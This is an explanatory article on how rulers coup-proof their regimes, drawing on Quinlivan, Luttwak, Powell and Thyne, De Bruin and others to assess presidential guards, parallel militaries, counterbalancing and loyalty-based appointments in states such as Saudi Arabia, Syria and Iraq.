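# Coup-proofing: how rulers guard against their own armies, and how well it works

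## What is a coup, and what is coup-proofing?

Coup-proofing is what a regime does to keep its own armed forces from overthrowing it. Typical measures are a presidential guard with its own tanks, commanders from the ruler's family or tribe, high pay for officers, and several security services that watch the army and one another. The best-known study of the practice, *Coup-Proofing* by the RAND Corporation analyst Quinlivan (1999), describes the methods used in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, and defines the term as "the set of actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup". Under this definition, a measure counts if the ruler takes it to prevent a coup, whether or not it works.

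Arab rulers had reason to fear coups. By Quinlivan's figures, Arab states went through fifty-five coup attempts between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and about half succeeded. Syria had three successful coups in 1949 alone.

A ruler needs an army to protect him from foreign states, rebels and crowds in the capital, but a force strong enough to protect him is also strong enough to overthrow him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Coup-proofing is an attempt to manage it by organizing the armed forces so that they can fight the ruler's enemies but not overthrow him. Scholars disagree about how severe the dilemma is. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, use a formal model to argue that a strong outside enemy can make officers more loyal, since whoever seizes the state must then deal with that enemy. Paine (2022) points out that an army can also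 be disloyal by standing aside during an uprising.

### What counts as a coup

Quinlivan uses Edward Luttwak's account of coups in *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968), which is written as a manual for plotters. In Luttwak's account, a coup starts inside the state. The plotters infiltrate a "small but critical segment of the state apparatus", such as a tank brigade near the capital and a few officers at headquarters, and use it to cut off the government's control of the rest. They don't have to defeat the army, because most soldiers and officials take no part, and the plotters count on them to accept the new leaders once the old ones have gone.

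A ruler can use this to decide where to put his defences. The outcome depends on who holds the capital in the first hours, before people outside the conspiracy have picked a side. S. E. Finer, a British political scientist, wrote in his foreword to the book that governments might use it to see coups coming. Based on the evidence of Iraq and Syria, Quinlivan thought it may have been more useful for preventing coups than for plotting them.

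Luttwak describes the mechanism well, but deciding whether a particular event was a coup requires a more precise definition. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) compared the definitions in fourteen earlier studies and settled on a compromise. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and open move by soldiers, or by others who hold positions in the state, to remove the chief executive.

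A coup is carried out by people within the state, whereas a revolution or a civil war draws in large numbers of people with no position in it. Invasions don't count either, so Powell and Thyne exclude the fall of Idi Amin, whom Tanzania's army drove out of Uganda in 1979. An event can still be a coup if the plotters had foreign help. Powell and Thyne include the 1953 overthrow of the Iranian prime minister Mohammad Mosaddegh because Iranians carried it out, although it would probably not have happened without the CIA. The plotters don't have to be soldiers. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup in 1962, but it failed because too few in the military would back him.

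Assassinations are harder to distinguish from coups. Quinlivan separates them by aim, since an assassin wants the ruler gone, whereas coup plotters also want to take over the government. A killing can therefore be part of a coup, as when officers overthrew and killed King Faisal II of Iraq in 1958. Powell and Thyne exclude the 1994 killing of President Habyarimana of Rwanda on the grounds that it came from outside the government. Whether that is correct depends on who shot down his plane, which is still disputed.

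Powell and Thyne's definition also excludes events in which nobody tried to unseat the chief executive or nobody broke the law. Some Nepalese policemen once revolted against their officers over bad food, which was a mutiny. Thailand's army chief bluntly advised the prime minister to step down during mass protests in 2008, which was legal pressure. Powell and Thyne also exclude a leader's seizure of extra powers for himself, which writers on Latin America call an *autogolpe*, or self-coup. They set no minimum level of violence, since most coups are bloodless.

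These distinctions matter for judging coup-proofing because it guards against only one way of losing power. A guard that can hold the palace against a mutinous brigade may be of little use against a neighbour's army, and measures that protect a ruler from his officers may weaken him against other enemies.

### Risk, attempt and success

People often say that a country "has a coup problem" without specifying whether a coup is likely, has been attempted, or has succeeded.

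Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt only if it is visible. They leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them to justify arrests. In October 2000, for example, the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, but Powell and Thyne record no attempt because none of the officers had acted. They count an attempt as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet officials who detained Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 held power for three days, so their attempt counts as a failure.

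Powell and Thyne concede that their one-week threshold for a successful coup is somewhat arbitrary. Judging success by whether the plotters installed a government of their choosing would require knowing what they wanted. The officers who overthrew Mauritania's president in 2005 later held elections and barred soldiers from standing, but it would be odd to call their coup a failure. The one-week rule is also practical. When Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 to their running list, they marked the entry as tentative and gave themselves a week to record the outcome.

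The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 coup events worldwide from 1945 to early 2026. Of these, 472 succeeded, 408 failed, and 281 were conspiracies that never reached an attempt. Excluding the conspiracies, a little over half succeeded, which is close to Quinlivan's proportion for the Arab states. Counts depend heavily on the definition, and the Cline Center's is broad enough to include self-coups. The online manuscript *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports that, under Powell and Thyne's narrower definition, coups removed 245 leaders between 1950 and 2024.

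Coup risk can be high even when no one is attempting a coup. In *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk*, Belkin and Schofer (2003) compare Syria and France. When they wrote, neither country had seen a successful coup for more than thirty years (Syria's last was in 1970, France's in 1958), yet any specialist would have put the risk much higher in Syria. They define coup risk as the probability of an attempt, successful or not, and trace it to slow-changing features of state and society, treating an officer's grievance or a sudden crisis as a trigger. They liken this to heart disease, in which cholesterol raises the long-term risk and a stressful event may set off the attack on a particular day.

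One measure of coup risk uses three features: a weak civil society, a government with little accepted right to rule, and a successful coup within the past ten years. Germany in 1920 shows why civil society matters. Wolfgang Kapp's putsch took the Chancellery in Berlin, and the government escaped to Dresden. But the rest of the state and the public would not accept Kapp, and a general strike and armed revolts drove him out of the country.

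The measure does identify countries at higher risk of a coup. Belkin and Schofer counted coups and attempts between 1960 and 2000, treating each country in each year as one case. They found seven in the quarter of cases with the lowest risk scores and 198 in the quarter with the highest, or about one for every seven cases. The score includes past coups, which explains some of the gap but hardly all of it.

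A country that goes a long time without a coup may have no coup problem, or it may have a serious one that its ruler is holding down. Belkin and Schofer put the industrial democracies in the first group and Syria under Hafez al-Asad, who took power in 1970, in the second. In the 1950s and 1960s, Syria faced a high risk of coups without effective protection. Counting coups alone therefore can't show whether protection works. Protection can also affect attempts and successes differently. A force that rivals the army might fail to deter plotters but still defeat them once they act.

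### Motive and opportunity

The literature on coups has long separated the motive to launch one from the opportunity. Motives include officers' personal grievances, the army's grievances as an institution, and ambition. Luttwak gave three preconditions for opportunity: only a small part of the population takes part in politics, no foreign power can thwart the plot, and the state's institutions are concentrated in one political centre. For Finer, opportunity comes from a war that makes civilians dependent on the army, a domestic crisis such as a civil war, or great popularity for the armed forces.

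Belkin and Schofer object that "opportunity" lumps together two situations. American officers have no opportunity for a coup because courts, press and civilian institutions are strong, without the president having to guard against one. Syrian officers under Asad had none because he had bought off the army, divided it and packed it with supporters to prevent a coup. If he had stopped, conspiracies would probably have returned.

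With that correction, the distinction is still useful for sorting what rulers do. Quinlivan's list includes measures that make officers less willing to attempt a coup and measures that make them less able to.

### Quinlivan's five elements

Quinlivan found the same five elements in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria: the use of special loyalties, a parallel military, several overlapping security agencies, technical expertise in the regular army, and the money to pay for these measures. In a note, he credits the list's recommendations and terminology to Donald Horowitz, who wrote about preventing coups in ethnically divided states in *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985). Horowitz had recognised in the list many of the principles colonial powers used to recruit local troops. In Syria, for example, the French drew officers from Alawites, Druze, Isma'ilis, Christians and Kurds, and took few from the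 Sunni Muslim majority. Those factions conspired with and against one another for twenty years after independence, so this way of recruiting did not by itself make anyone safe.

**Special loyalties.** The ruler gives the posts from which someone could launch a coup to men who share his family, tribe or sect, and is less strict about other posts. This mainly makes the men in those key posts less willing to attempt a coup, since they can expect to fall with him. Quinlivan calls the trusted group a "community of trust" and calculates how many security forces one could supply. Alawites, Asad's sect, made up about 12 percent of Syrians, and men aged 20 to 39 made up 11.4 percent of the population. If every Alawite man of that age had joined the security forces, there would have been 13.7 of them per 1,000 Syrians. Ordinary policing in the United States takes a little over 2 per 1,000, while keeping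 order by force in Northern Ireland took about 20. A sect of that size can just about police a country if nearly all its men enlist, but it can't supply a large field army as well. Saddam Hussein's tribe, at 0.1 percent of Iraqis, could not have filled one division.

A ruler who wants a big army therefore has to arm people he doesn't specially trust, and he sets against them a parallel military, a smaller force that he does trust. This force has to be large, loyal and close enough to engage, and perhaps defeat, any disloyal units near the centres of power, but it need not be able to win a civil war. Quinlivan adds that it should have the same heavy weapons as the army, so that plotters have to take it seriously, and should answer to the ruler through a channel outside the defence ministry. Its men must also believe that they can face regular units. Saudi Arabia stationed its regular army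 near the borders and put garrisons of the National Guard, which recruits from loyal tribes, between the army and the capital. A parallel military directly affects plotters' ability to carry out a coup, and only indirectly their wish to.

Rulers set up overlapping security agencies that watch the army and one another, each with its own line to the ruler. Rulers use more than one because a security service, unlike an army, can ruin a ruler by doing nothing. Quinlivan compares the arrangement to a market with many sellers and one demanding buyer, since a service that keeps quiet about a plot risks having a competitor report it.

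**Expertness.** Many rulers who fear a coup avoid training their officers well, but Quinlivan argues that training makes officers less willing to attempt one because they see the risk as higher. A skilled officer understands more clearly what a coup would take. Faced with a parallel military, he concludes that he needs several times its strength and must bring more units into the plot. That adds conspirators and messages between them, which gives the security services more chances to overhear. Meanwhile, the regime tries to break down officers' loyalty to the officer corps. The reasoning is neat, but Quinlivan names no officers who gave up a coup on these grounds, and expertness is the least secure item on his list.

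**Funding.** Guards and informers are expensive. Oil revenue paid for them in Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Syria had less cash and paid partly in import licences and by tolerating smuggling that profited security officials. Rulers also use money to buy loyalty directly. The Saudi National Guard distributes subsidies to the tribes, which let them stay on their traditional lands and remind them of what they owe the ruling family.

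Quinlivan's main evidence that the package works is that all three regimes had survived, which leaves open how many others did similar things and fell. His list also omits some common measures. Belkin and Schofer mention political indoctrination and bribery, which reduce officers' willingness to attempt a coup, and moving, arresting or even executing officers before they can build a following, which reduces their ability to carry one out. Most of these measures also have effects the ruler doesn't want. A purge breaks up a network of potential plotters but gives the remaining officers a reason to strike before they are purged too. A presidential guard that takes the best tanks makes the palace harder to seize, but it also gives the regular army a grievance.

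## Do rival armed forces stop coups?

Counterbalancing means setting up armed forces, called counterweights, that are outside the regular army's command and can resist it. Some have heavy weapons, such as the parallel militaries of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Others are lighter, such as small presidential guards, militarised police and party militias. Jin (2024), in *Coup-proofing: latent concept and measurement*, calls counterbalancing the most widely used form of coup-proofing. Political scientists have tested its effects across many countries, and some of their results conflict. The best-supported finding is that counterweights help to defeat coups that have already begun. There is much less evidence that they discourage officers from attempting coups.

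### What a counterweight does during a coup

Coups often start with a few units moving on several places in the capital at once. The plotters want the radio and television stations, so that they can announce their victory before anyone contests it, and the airport and main bridges, to keep loyal troops out. Above all they want the ruler, because they can use him to persuade everyone else to give up. Luttwak advised sending a special squad for him at the start, while the plotters still had surprise on their side. In Mali in 2020, soldiers seized President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta and made him read out his resignation on national television, where he asked viewers whether he really had a choice.

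A counterweight has to prevent this within hours, so it needs to be in or very near the capital, with its weapons to hand. It must also take orders from someone the plotters don't control, such as the ruler himself, the ruling party or the interior ministry. If the guard's orders came through army headquarters, a plotting general could tell it to stand down. When the attack comes, the guard closes off the palace and holds positions it has prepared. Meanwhile the ruler can telephone commanders who have not yet picked a side.

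South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, survived a coup attempt in 1960 with the help of his presidential guard. Early on 11 November, rebel troops surrounded his palace in Saigon while others seized the broadcasting stations, occupied army headquarters and closed the airport. But the guard had learned that the rebels were coming, and its gunfire kept them out of the palace. While the guard held out, Diem's aides appealed to two infantry divisions outside the city. The divisions' officers stayed loyal, and their troops entered Saigon, surrounded the rebels and forced them to surrender.

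Diem's guard only had to delay a few rebel units of the South Vietnamese army until other people could act. The counterweight's strength matters relative to the units the plotters have won over, not the whole army, and Luttwak thought even one loyal formation could defeat an attempt. Quinlivan points out that a parallel military also lets a ruler keep a much larger regular army, and send it abroad with more confidence, because a force at home could stop it if it rebelled.

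He also separates the parallel military from the ruler's bodyguards, who mainly protect against assassins. The parallel military has to stop troops from reaching the capital, which is a job for ground forces. Rulers restrain their air forces in other ways. The Saudi air force, for example, commonly limits fuel for training flights, which limits the aircraft's range.

### The Saudi National Guard

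Saudi Arabia's National Guard is older than the army it balances. Ibn Saud, the founder of the kingdom, conquered it with Bedouin tribes from the Nejd, the region around Riyadh, as well as townsmen and religious warriors called the Ikhwan. In 1929 the Ikhwan revolted because he had tried to stop them raiding old rivals now living across a border under British protection. He kept many of the tribes and the religious leaders on his side, and won. According to Quinlivan, the Guard still recruits from the tribes that stood by him. The regular army draws heavily on the Hejaz, the western region that Ibn Saud took from its king, and some of the army's earliest units had served that king.

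In the 1970s, the Saudi government decided where to station the two forces. After a defence survey in 1974, it chose to send the regular army to expensive new military cities near the borders, along likely invasion routes. A separate plan sent part of the National Guard to Hufuf, to protect oil installations in the Eastern Province, where the population is Shiite, and put its other large units in the tribal areas around the capital, with key garrisons at Riyadh, Jeddah and Ha'il. A mutinous brigade at the border would therefore have to travel a long way, in plain view, and then get past the Guard. Stationing the army near the borders also helps defend the country against invasion, which probably makes it easier for officers to accept.

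In the late 1990s the Saudi army had nine brigades and the National Guard had eight, not counting a separate Royal Guard regiment. Eight of the army's brigades were armoured or mechanised, against three of the Guard's, so the army would have had the advantage in open country. But the Guard's traditional task is to hold or retake cities, and its main bases are in tribal areas from which it could recapture the places that Ibn Saud once conquered. During a struggle over the succession with his brother Faisal, Ibn Saud's son King Saud believed that the danger to him came from educated people in the cities, and he reportedly threatened to send the tribes against them.

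When Quinlivan wrote, the Saudis had expanded neither force, despite many proposals to do so. He suggests that the ruling family may have feared what a more widely recruited army would do, or may have shared the traditional disdain for regular soldiering. The family has kept power, but one country's history can't show how much of that is due to the Guard and how much to oil money or marriages with the tribes.

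### Obstacles to plotting and reasons to resist

Political scientists have proposed two ways in which a counterweight could make a coup fail.

Rival forces may prevent coups by making it harder for plotters to coordinate. In a unified army, senior commanders meet often for ordinary reasons and can use those meetings to plot without attracting notice. If enough of them agree, they may be able to take power by announcing that they have done so, without moving any troops. The commanders of separate forces rarely meet. An army general who starts visiting the head of the presidential guard will attract attention, and if he stays away he has to launch the coup without knowing what the guard will do. Powell (2012), in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, expected rival forces to make plots harder to organize in this way.

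The other concerns the guards' own interests. A presidential guard or militia depends on the ruler's distrust of the army for its pay, weapons and standing. If the army takes power, its leaders have good reason to disband the guard, partly because the old ruler might use it to fight his way back. The plotters can promise that the guard will keep its privileges, but nothing forces them to honour the promise once they are in office. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It gives the guard a reason to fight even if its men don't much like the ruler.

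If coordination were the main obstacle to a coup, a ruler designing a guard would want to keep the commanders of his forces apart and could worry less about whether each force would fight. If resistance matters more, he needs men who know they would lose a great deal under a new government.

### De Bruin's evidence on attempts that fail

The political scientist Erica De Bruin tested both mechanisms in *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), using cross-national data and sixteen case studies. Existing datasets on counterweights covered limited periods and regions and were inconsistent about which forces to include, so she compiled her own, drawing on more than 1,200 sources for the first 65 countries. The finished State Security Forces dataset, which she describes in *Mapping coercive institutions* (2021), covers 375 forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010. It records how governments organize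 and command forces such as interior troops, militias and presidential guards. A force counts as a counterweight if it is outside the army's chain of command and close enough to the capital to intervene.

She found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. This is unlikely to be because these rulers have weaker armies, which would be worse at carrying out a coup. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, her book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) found only weak correlations between military strength and the success of coups, and between military strength and counterbalancing.

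De Bruin used case studies of sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, to examine why attempts fail. She looked for signs that the plotters had struggled to coordinate with other forces, and that those forces had resisted or the plotters had feared they would. Resistance mattered much more than coordination problems. Her fuller histories include Kenya under Daniel arap Moi, Morocco under Hassan II and Panama under Manuel Noriega, and counterbalancing affected the outcome in all three. Sixteen cases are too few to estimate reliably how often each mechanism operates, but they do show what soldiers did once a coup was under way, which a count of security forces can't.

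Forces meant to counterbalance the army do not always resist a coup. In April 1965, about a thousand soldiers arrested President Reid Cabral of the Dominican Republic. Members of the National Police, which was supposed to balance the army, joined the rebels or took off their uniforms and disappeared into the crowds. In Mali in 2020, the National Guard protected foreign embassies but otherwise did not intervene. In both cases the plotters had captured the president, so these forces had much less to gain by resisting. Rival forces may therefore have more reason to fight while the ruler is still free, which makes protecting him in the first hour especially important.

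### Keeping the ruler out of the plotters' hands

Excluding self-coups, there were 387 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2017, of which 193 succeeded and 194 failed by Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule. In a statistical model that holds other conditions, such as the country's income and whether a general led the coup, at their median values, plotters have about an 84 percent chance of success if they capture the ruler and a 25 percent chance if they don't. Capture includes cases where the ruler later escaped or died in custody. It doesn't include cases where rebels surrounded the ruler but never seized him, as with Diem.

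A presidential guard lowers plotters' chance of capturing the ruler from about 56 to 28 percent. Generals are more likely to succeed than other plotters because they can give orders to troops who know nothing of the plot, but a guard lowers their chance too, from 69 to 39 percent.

These estimates give a rough idea of how much a guard lowers a coup's chance of success. If plotters capture the ruler in 56 percent of attempts, and 84 percent of those attempts and 25 percent of the rest succeed, then about 58 percent succeed overall. With a guard, the figure is about 42 percent. This calculation assumes that capturing the ruler makes a coup succeed, which is only partly true. A well-prepared plot is more likely both to find the president and to win, so some of the gap between 84 and 25 percent must come from the quality of the plot. The calculation also leaves out anything a guard does besides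 protecting the ruler.

Another reason for caution is that the estimates of capture leave out attempts in which the presidential guard had joined the conspiracy. That makes sense for measuring how well a loyal guard does its job, but a ruler who creates a guard doesn't know in advance that it will stay loyal. The estimates also leave out attempts launched while the ruler was abroad, when a palace guard could not have affected whether he was captured.

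A large rival force can fail to stop a coup if the ruler has no presidential guard, as happened in Bangladesh in 1975. President Mujib distrusted his army and had built up a militia of some 30,000 men, the Jatiyo Rakki Bahini, with better pay and faster promotion than the army offered, but he had no presidential guard. On 15 August, two army battalions under junior officers entered Dhaka. Some of the troops surrounded the militia's posts so that it couldn't deploy, and others went to Mujib's house, where they met almost no resistance. They broke in while he was telephoning for help and killed him. The militia in the capital surrendered.

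The cross-national data fit this explanation. The total number of counterweights a ruler had was not clearly related to whether plotters captured him, once the model controlled for whether one of them was a presidential guard. The total also had no clear effect on whether the coup succeeded. This may not contradict De Bruin, because the model of success controlled for capture. If counterweights work partly by keeping the ruler free, controlling for capture removes part of their effect.

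### The year after a new force appears

De Bruin found that counterbalancing was not associated with fewer coup attempts, although plotters ought to attempt fewer if counterweights make coups fail. The odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new security force.

De Bruin's explanation is that the army resents the new force. In Bangladesh, Mujib funded his militia at the expense of the army's budget, and officers could see that the president was preparing to do without them. Officers also have a reason to stage a coup soon, because a new force will be harder to defeat once it has recruited and trained. She thinks these risks help explain why more rulers don't counterbalance.

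The type of force may matter. Her book compares four rulers who set up counterweights in the 1960s and early 1970s. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba built up paramilitary police, and their efforts succeeded. Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana created a presidential guard and Modibo Keïta in Mali a popular militia, and soldiers overthrew both of them. In the wider data, coup attempts increased after rulers created militias or intelligence services, but there was no statistically significant increase after they created presidential guards or militarised police. The Strategy Bridge argues that some kinds of force seem to cause more grievance among existing soldiers than others. Police have ordinary duties, so army officers may find them less insulting than an armed party militia. Ghana fits this pattern poorly, because soldiers overthrew Nkrumah after he created a presidential guard,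 a type of force not clearly linked to more coup attempts in the wider data. Dividing the data by type also leaves fewer new forces in each group, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

De Bruin believes that counterbalancing provokes coup attempts, but she says she can't find evidence to rule out another explanation. A ruler who senses that his officers are restless may be more likely to create a new guard, and he may also be more likely to face a coup attempt whether or not he does.

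Other research suggests that the alternative is plausible. In *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects*, Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster used data from 1976 to 2005 to test whether a country's level of counterbalancing followed the level in similar countries. It did when the countries had a similar history of coups, but sharing a non-democratic form of government made no clear difference. They argue that rulers look abroad because experimenting at home is too dangerous. By a count they cite from West Africa between 1960 and 2004, fourteen leaders died violently on or after losing power, seventeen went into exile and twenty-one were arrested. If rulers take their cue from past coups, the countries that counterbalance were already at greater risk of coups than the ones that don't.

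But the bias could also run the other way. Jin notes that scholars disagree about when rulers coup-proof. Some find that they do it as the risk of a coup rises, and others that they do it as the risk falls, presumably because a ruler with little to fear can risk offending his officers. If most rulers wait for a safe moment, De Bruin's figures understate how much a new force provokes the army. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups (2025)* examines how dictators manage to split up their armed forces without the army retaliating, starting from recent work suggesting that timing is essential.

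If De Bruin is right about the cause, whether a counterweight is worth having depends on whether it lowers the success rate of coups enough to make up for the extra attempts it provokes. For example, a ruler who faces a 5 percent chance of an attempt each year, with half of all attempts succeeding, has a 2.5 percent yearly risk of losing power to a coup. If he creates a guard that cuts the success rate to 30 percent but doubles the chance of an attempt for one year, his risk rises to 3 percent in that year and falls to 1.5 percent in each year after it. These numbers are invented, but they show how a guard can be dangerous to create and still be useful to have. If the guard cut the success rate by less, or the army stayed angry for longer, the guard might never make up for the added risk. The example also leaves out the possibility that the guard fights and neither side wins quickly, which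 can turn a coup into a civil war.

### How many forces are enough?

De Bruin counts forces outside the army's command. Another approach measures how evenly a country's soldiers are divided among rival organizations. Counting the organizations alone would be misleading, since an army of 80,000 with a guard of 500 is hardly the same as two armies of equal size. Researchers therefore use an effective number of ground forces, borrowing an idea that political scientists also apply to parties in a parliament. The standard formula for an effective number is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

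N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here s₁ is the first force's share of all the soldiers, s₂ the second force's share, and so on. With an army of 80,000 and a guard of 20,000, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. Their squares, 0.64 and 0.04, add up to 0.68, so the effective number of forces is 1/0.68, or about 1.47. Two forces of 50,000 men each give an effective number of 2, and a single army gives 1. Squaring gives large forces more weight than small ones, so splitting the guard of 20,000 into four militias of 5,000 only raises the figure from 1.47 to about 1.54.

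The same calculation gives rough figures for the countries in Quinlivan's study. If every Saudi brigade counts equally, nine army brigades and eight National Guard brigades give an effective number of almost 2. Syria's nine regular divisions and two divisions in its parallel forces give about 1.4.

Powell found no significant relationship between the effective number of ground forces and either coup attempts or their success. He did find fewer attempts and fewer successes in countries with paramilitary forces.

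Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, argued that a null result of this kind may come from testing for a straight-line relationship. They expected the risk of a coup to fall as the armed forces became more evenly divided, up to about two equally strong organizations, and then to rise again as they were divided further. A straight-line test can miss this pattern because the fall and the rise cancel out. Their argument draws on research into collective action and polarization, meaning how far a population is split into large opposing camps. Polarization is greatest with two equal forces. Each faces one opponent of its own strength, so neither can move without expecting a serious fight. With four or five forces, this deadlock weakens. Each force is smaller, so a conspiracy inside it is easier to organize, and no single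 opponent is strong enough to be sure of stopping it if the others stand aside.

In data from 1975 to 1999, they found strong support for the U-shape in coup attempts, but not in whether those attempts succeeded. This is close to the reverse of De Bruin's result, in which counterweights affect success but don't reduce attempts.

Part of the disagreement probably arises because the studies measure different things. The effective number does not reflect where the forces are or who commands them. An army of 80,000 and a separate force of 20,000 score 1.47 whether the smaller force surrounds the palace or guards a distant frontier. A country may also divide its forces for reasons unrelated to coups, as Böhmelt and colleagues acknowledge. De Bruin's data avoid these problems because they include each force's command and location, but a count of counterweights treats a force of 500 men the same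 as one of 50,000. The periods also differ. A ruler's forces can be evenly divided for decades, whereas De Bruin's warning about new forces concerns a single year.

Jerg Gutmann of the University of Hamburg, reviewing De Bruin's book, wanted a direct comparison of the old and new measures, especially of how the results for coup success change between them. He was unimpressed by counterbalancing as a way to prevent attempts, partly because of work he had done with Martin Gassebner and others. They tested 66 proposed causes of coups in monthly data from 164 countries between 1952 and 2011. Results in this field often depend on which other variables a researcher includes, so they ran more than three million versions of the model to see which findings held up. Slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence were particularly likely to set off a coup, and a presidential guard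 can do little about any of them.

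## What happens when officers are chosen for loyalty, family or ethnic group?

A presidential guard protects a ruler only if its commander wants him to stay in power. The ruler also needs the support of whoever commands the tank brigade outside the capital and of the staff officers who could order it to move. Rulers therefore try to fill these posts with men they trust, even if that means passing over better soldiers, and they remove men they no longer trust. Both the appointments and the removals prevent some coups and provoke others.

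### Why a ruler might want a mediocre general

The loyalty-competence trade-off is the problem that a ruler's most capable subordinates may also be the most dangerous to him. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain this danger in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), which the political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls the first model of the trade-off in autocracies. In their account, a capable subordinate is dangerous because he is better at judging when betrayal will benefit him, rather than because he is more ambitious.

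In one model, a ruler appoints a vizier, a deputy powerful enough to bring him down by changing sides. The vizier will betray the ruler if he expects to gain by it. If he joins an enemy strong enough to win with his help, he shares the winnings, but if he joins a weaker one, the ruler survives and punishes him. A competent vizier can tell the two apart, so he can change sides with some confidence when a strong enemy approaches him. A poor judge can't trust his own impressions, so staying loyal is safer for him.

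A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that staying loyal is worth 1 to the vizier, joining a successful plot is worth 3, and joining a failed plot costs him 3. If q is the chance that the plot will succeed, he does better by betraying the ruler when

3q − 3(1 − q) > 1

which means when q is above two-thirds. Suppose also that three plotters in ten are strong. A mediocre vizier judges a plotter correctly 60 percent of the time. When a plotter looks strong to him, the chance that the man really is strong is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.28), or about 39 percent, so he stays loyal. An able vizier judges correctly 90 percent of the time. For him the chance is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 79 percent, and he changes sides. The ruler who appointed the able man has a 27 percent chance of being overthrown when a plotter appears, and the ruler who appointed the mediocre one has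 none.

A more secure ruler has less to fear from able subordinates. If only one plotter in twenty is strong, a plotter whom an able vizier judges to be strong still has only a 32 percent chance of success, so the vizier stays loyal. The model therefore predicts that threatened rulers will appoint worse subordinates than secure ones, although they probably need good ones more. Appointing an incompetent vizier doesn't always help, however. If seven plotters in ten are strong, a vizier with no judgement will join every plot, because most would succeed.

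In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the model's inventors called it a "toy model", like the simplified atom in school physics. He thought it gave a rough idea of how things work but was often impractical for precise forecasts. Several of its assumptions are doubtful for armies. The vizier decides alone, whereas a general considering a coup has to guess what other commanders will do. The model also treats skill at the job and skill at judging plots as the same thing, but a good tank commander may be a poor judge of plots. And the vizier can help someone else take power but cannot take it himself. Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja are working on a theory in which the ruler's right-hand man can try to replace him.

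Quinlivan seems to contradict the model when he argues that well-trained officers are less likely to attempt a coup because they understand how hard it is. Both can be right. If a ruler has a strong parallel military, most plots against him are hopeless, and an officer with good judgement will see that. If plots often have a fair chance, good judgement helps an officer pick one that is likely to succeed.

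Another explanation for the trade-off is that a competent subordinate has less reason to defend the ruler, because he can hope that the next one will employ him. In Zakharov's *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016), the subordinate chooses how loyal to be, and his choice affects the ruler's chance of survival. The ruler can get both loyalty and competence by appointing someone who is good at his job but whom no successor would want to keep.

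### Why rulers trust their own group

Rulers often look for loyal officers among their relatives, their tribe or their sect, partly because these men are easier to judge. A ruler can't observe loyalty directly, but he has known his cousins since childhood and can ask about a man from his own tribe. The family can also put pressure on a member who misbehaves. Quinlivan describes Ibn Saud, who began his conquest of Arabia with about sixty men, as acting on the old idea that group feeling comes only from blood relationship or something like it.

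Members of the ruler's group also have reason to defend him, even if they don't admire him, because they expect to suffer if he falls. His successors may treat them all as accomplices, whatever each one did. This happened in Uganda after Idi Amin overthrew Milton Obote in 1971. Obote had relied on soldiers from his own group, the Langi, and from the allied Acholi, and Amin massacred troops from both groups over the following months and years.

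If group ties keep officers loyal to the ruler in this way, he has less need to keep them weak or untrained. McMahon (2015) argues in *Protecting the State* that rulers can leave a force more able to act if its members are less willing to act against them. This challenges the usual view that choosing officers for their political ties harms an army's performance. McMahon tests the argument on the Iraqi army during the 1980s war with Iran, when Saddam Hussein drew many commanders from his home region of Tikrit. Some trade-off remains, because a ruler who recruits only from a small group has fewer talented people to choose from.

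Choosing officers from the ruler's own group gives him less protection against rivals inside it. An Alawite officer who replaces an Alawite president can promise the sect that it will keep its privileges, so its members have less to fear from his coup than from an outsider's. Hafez al-Asad took power in Syria in 1970 by removing Salah Jadid, who was also an Alawite. Such groups are also less united than outsiders may think. The Alawites share a religion but belong to four large tribal confederations made up of many separate tribes. A ruler who wants a closer bond has to choose officers from his tribe or family, which leaves him far fewer men.

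### How many men one group can supply

Quinlivan's arithmetic shows how quickly a ruler runs out of trusted men. The number of security personnel that a group can supply for every 1,000 people in the country is

1,000 × (group's share of the population) × (men of military age as a share of the population)

This assumes that the group has the same mix of ages as everyone else. For the Alawites, 1,000 × 0.12 × 0.114 gives the 13.7 mentioned earlier. Adding men aged 40 to 49 raises the figure to 18.4, still short of the 20 or so needed to keep order by force. To reach 20 with only men aged 20 to 39, a Syrian group would need to be about 17.5 percent of the population. In Iraq, where men of that age made up a larger share of the population, about 14.4 percent would be enough.

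The table applies the same calculation to the groups on whom the three regimes relied, using Quinlivan's rough estimates of their size.

| Group | Share of country's population | Men aged 20 to 39 per 1,000 people, if all of them served |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Saud family, Saudi Arabia | 0.2% | 0.3 |
| Al-Bu Nasir, Saddam Hussein's tribe, Iraq | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Alawites, Syria | 12% | 13.7 |
| Sunni Arabs, Iraq | 20% | 27.8 |

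Iraq's Sunni Arabs look numerous enough to police the country only because the calculation counts every man as serving. If half of them served, the figure would fall to 13.9, and no government could recruit even half without leaving the group's farms, shops and offices badly short of workers. The calculation also assumes that every member is reliable, which Saddam Hussein did not believe about Sunni Arabs in general.

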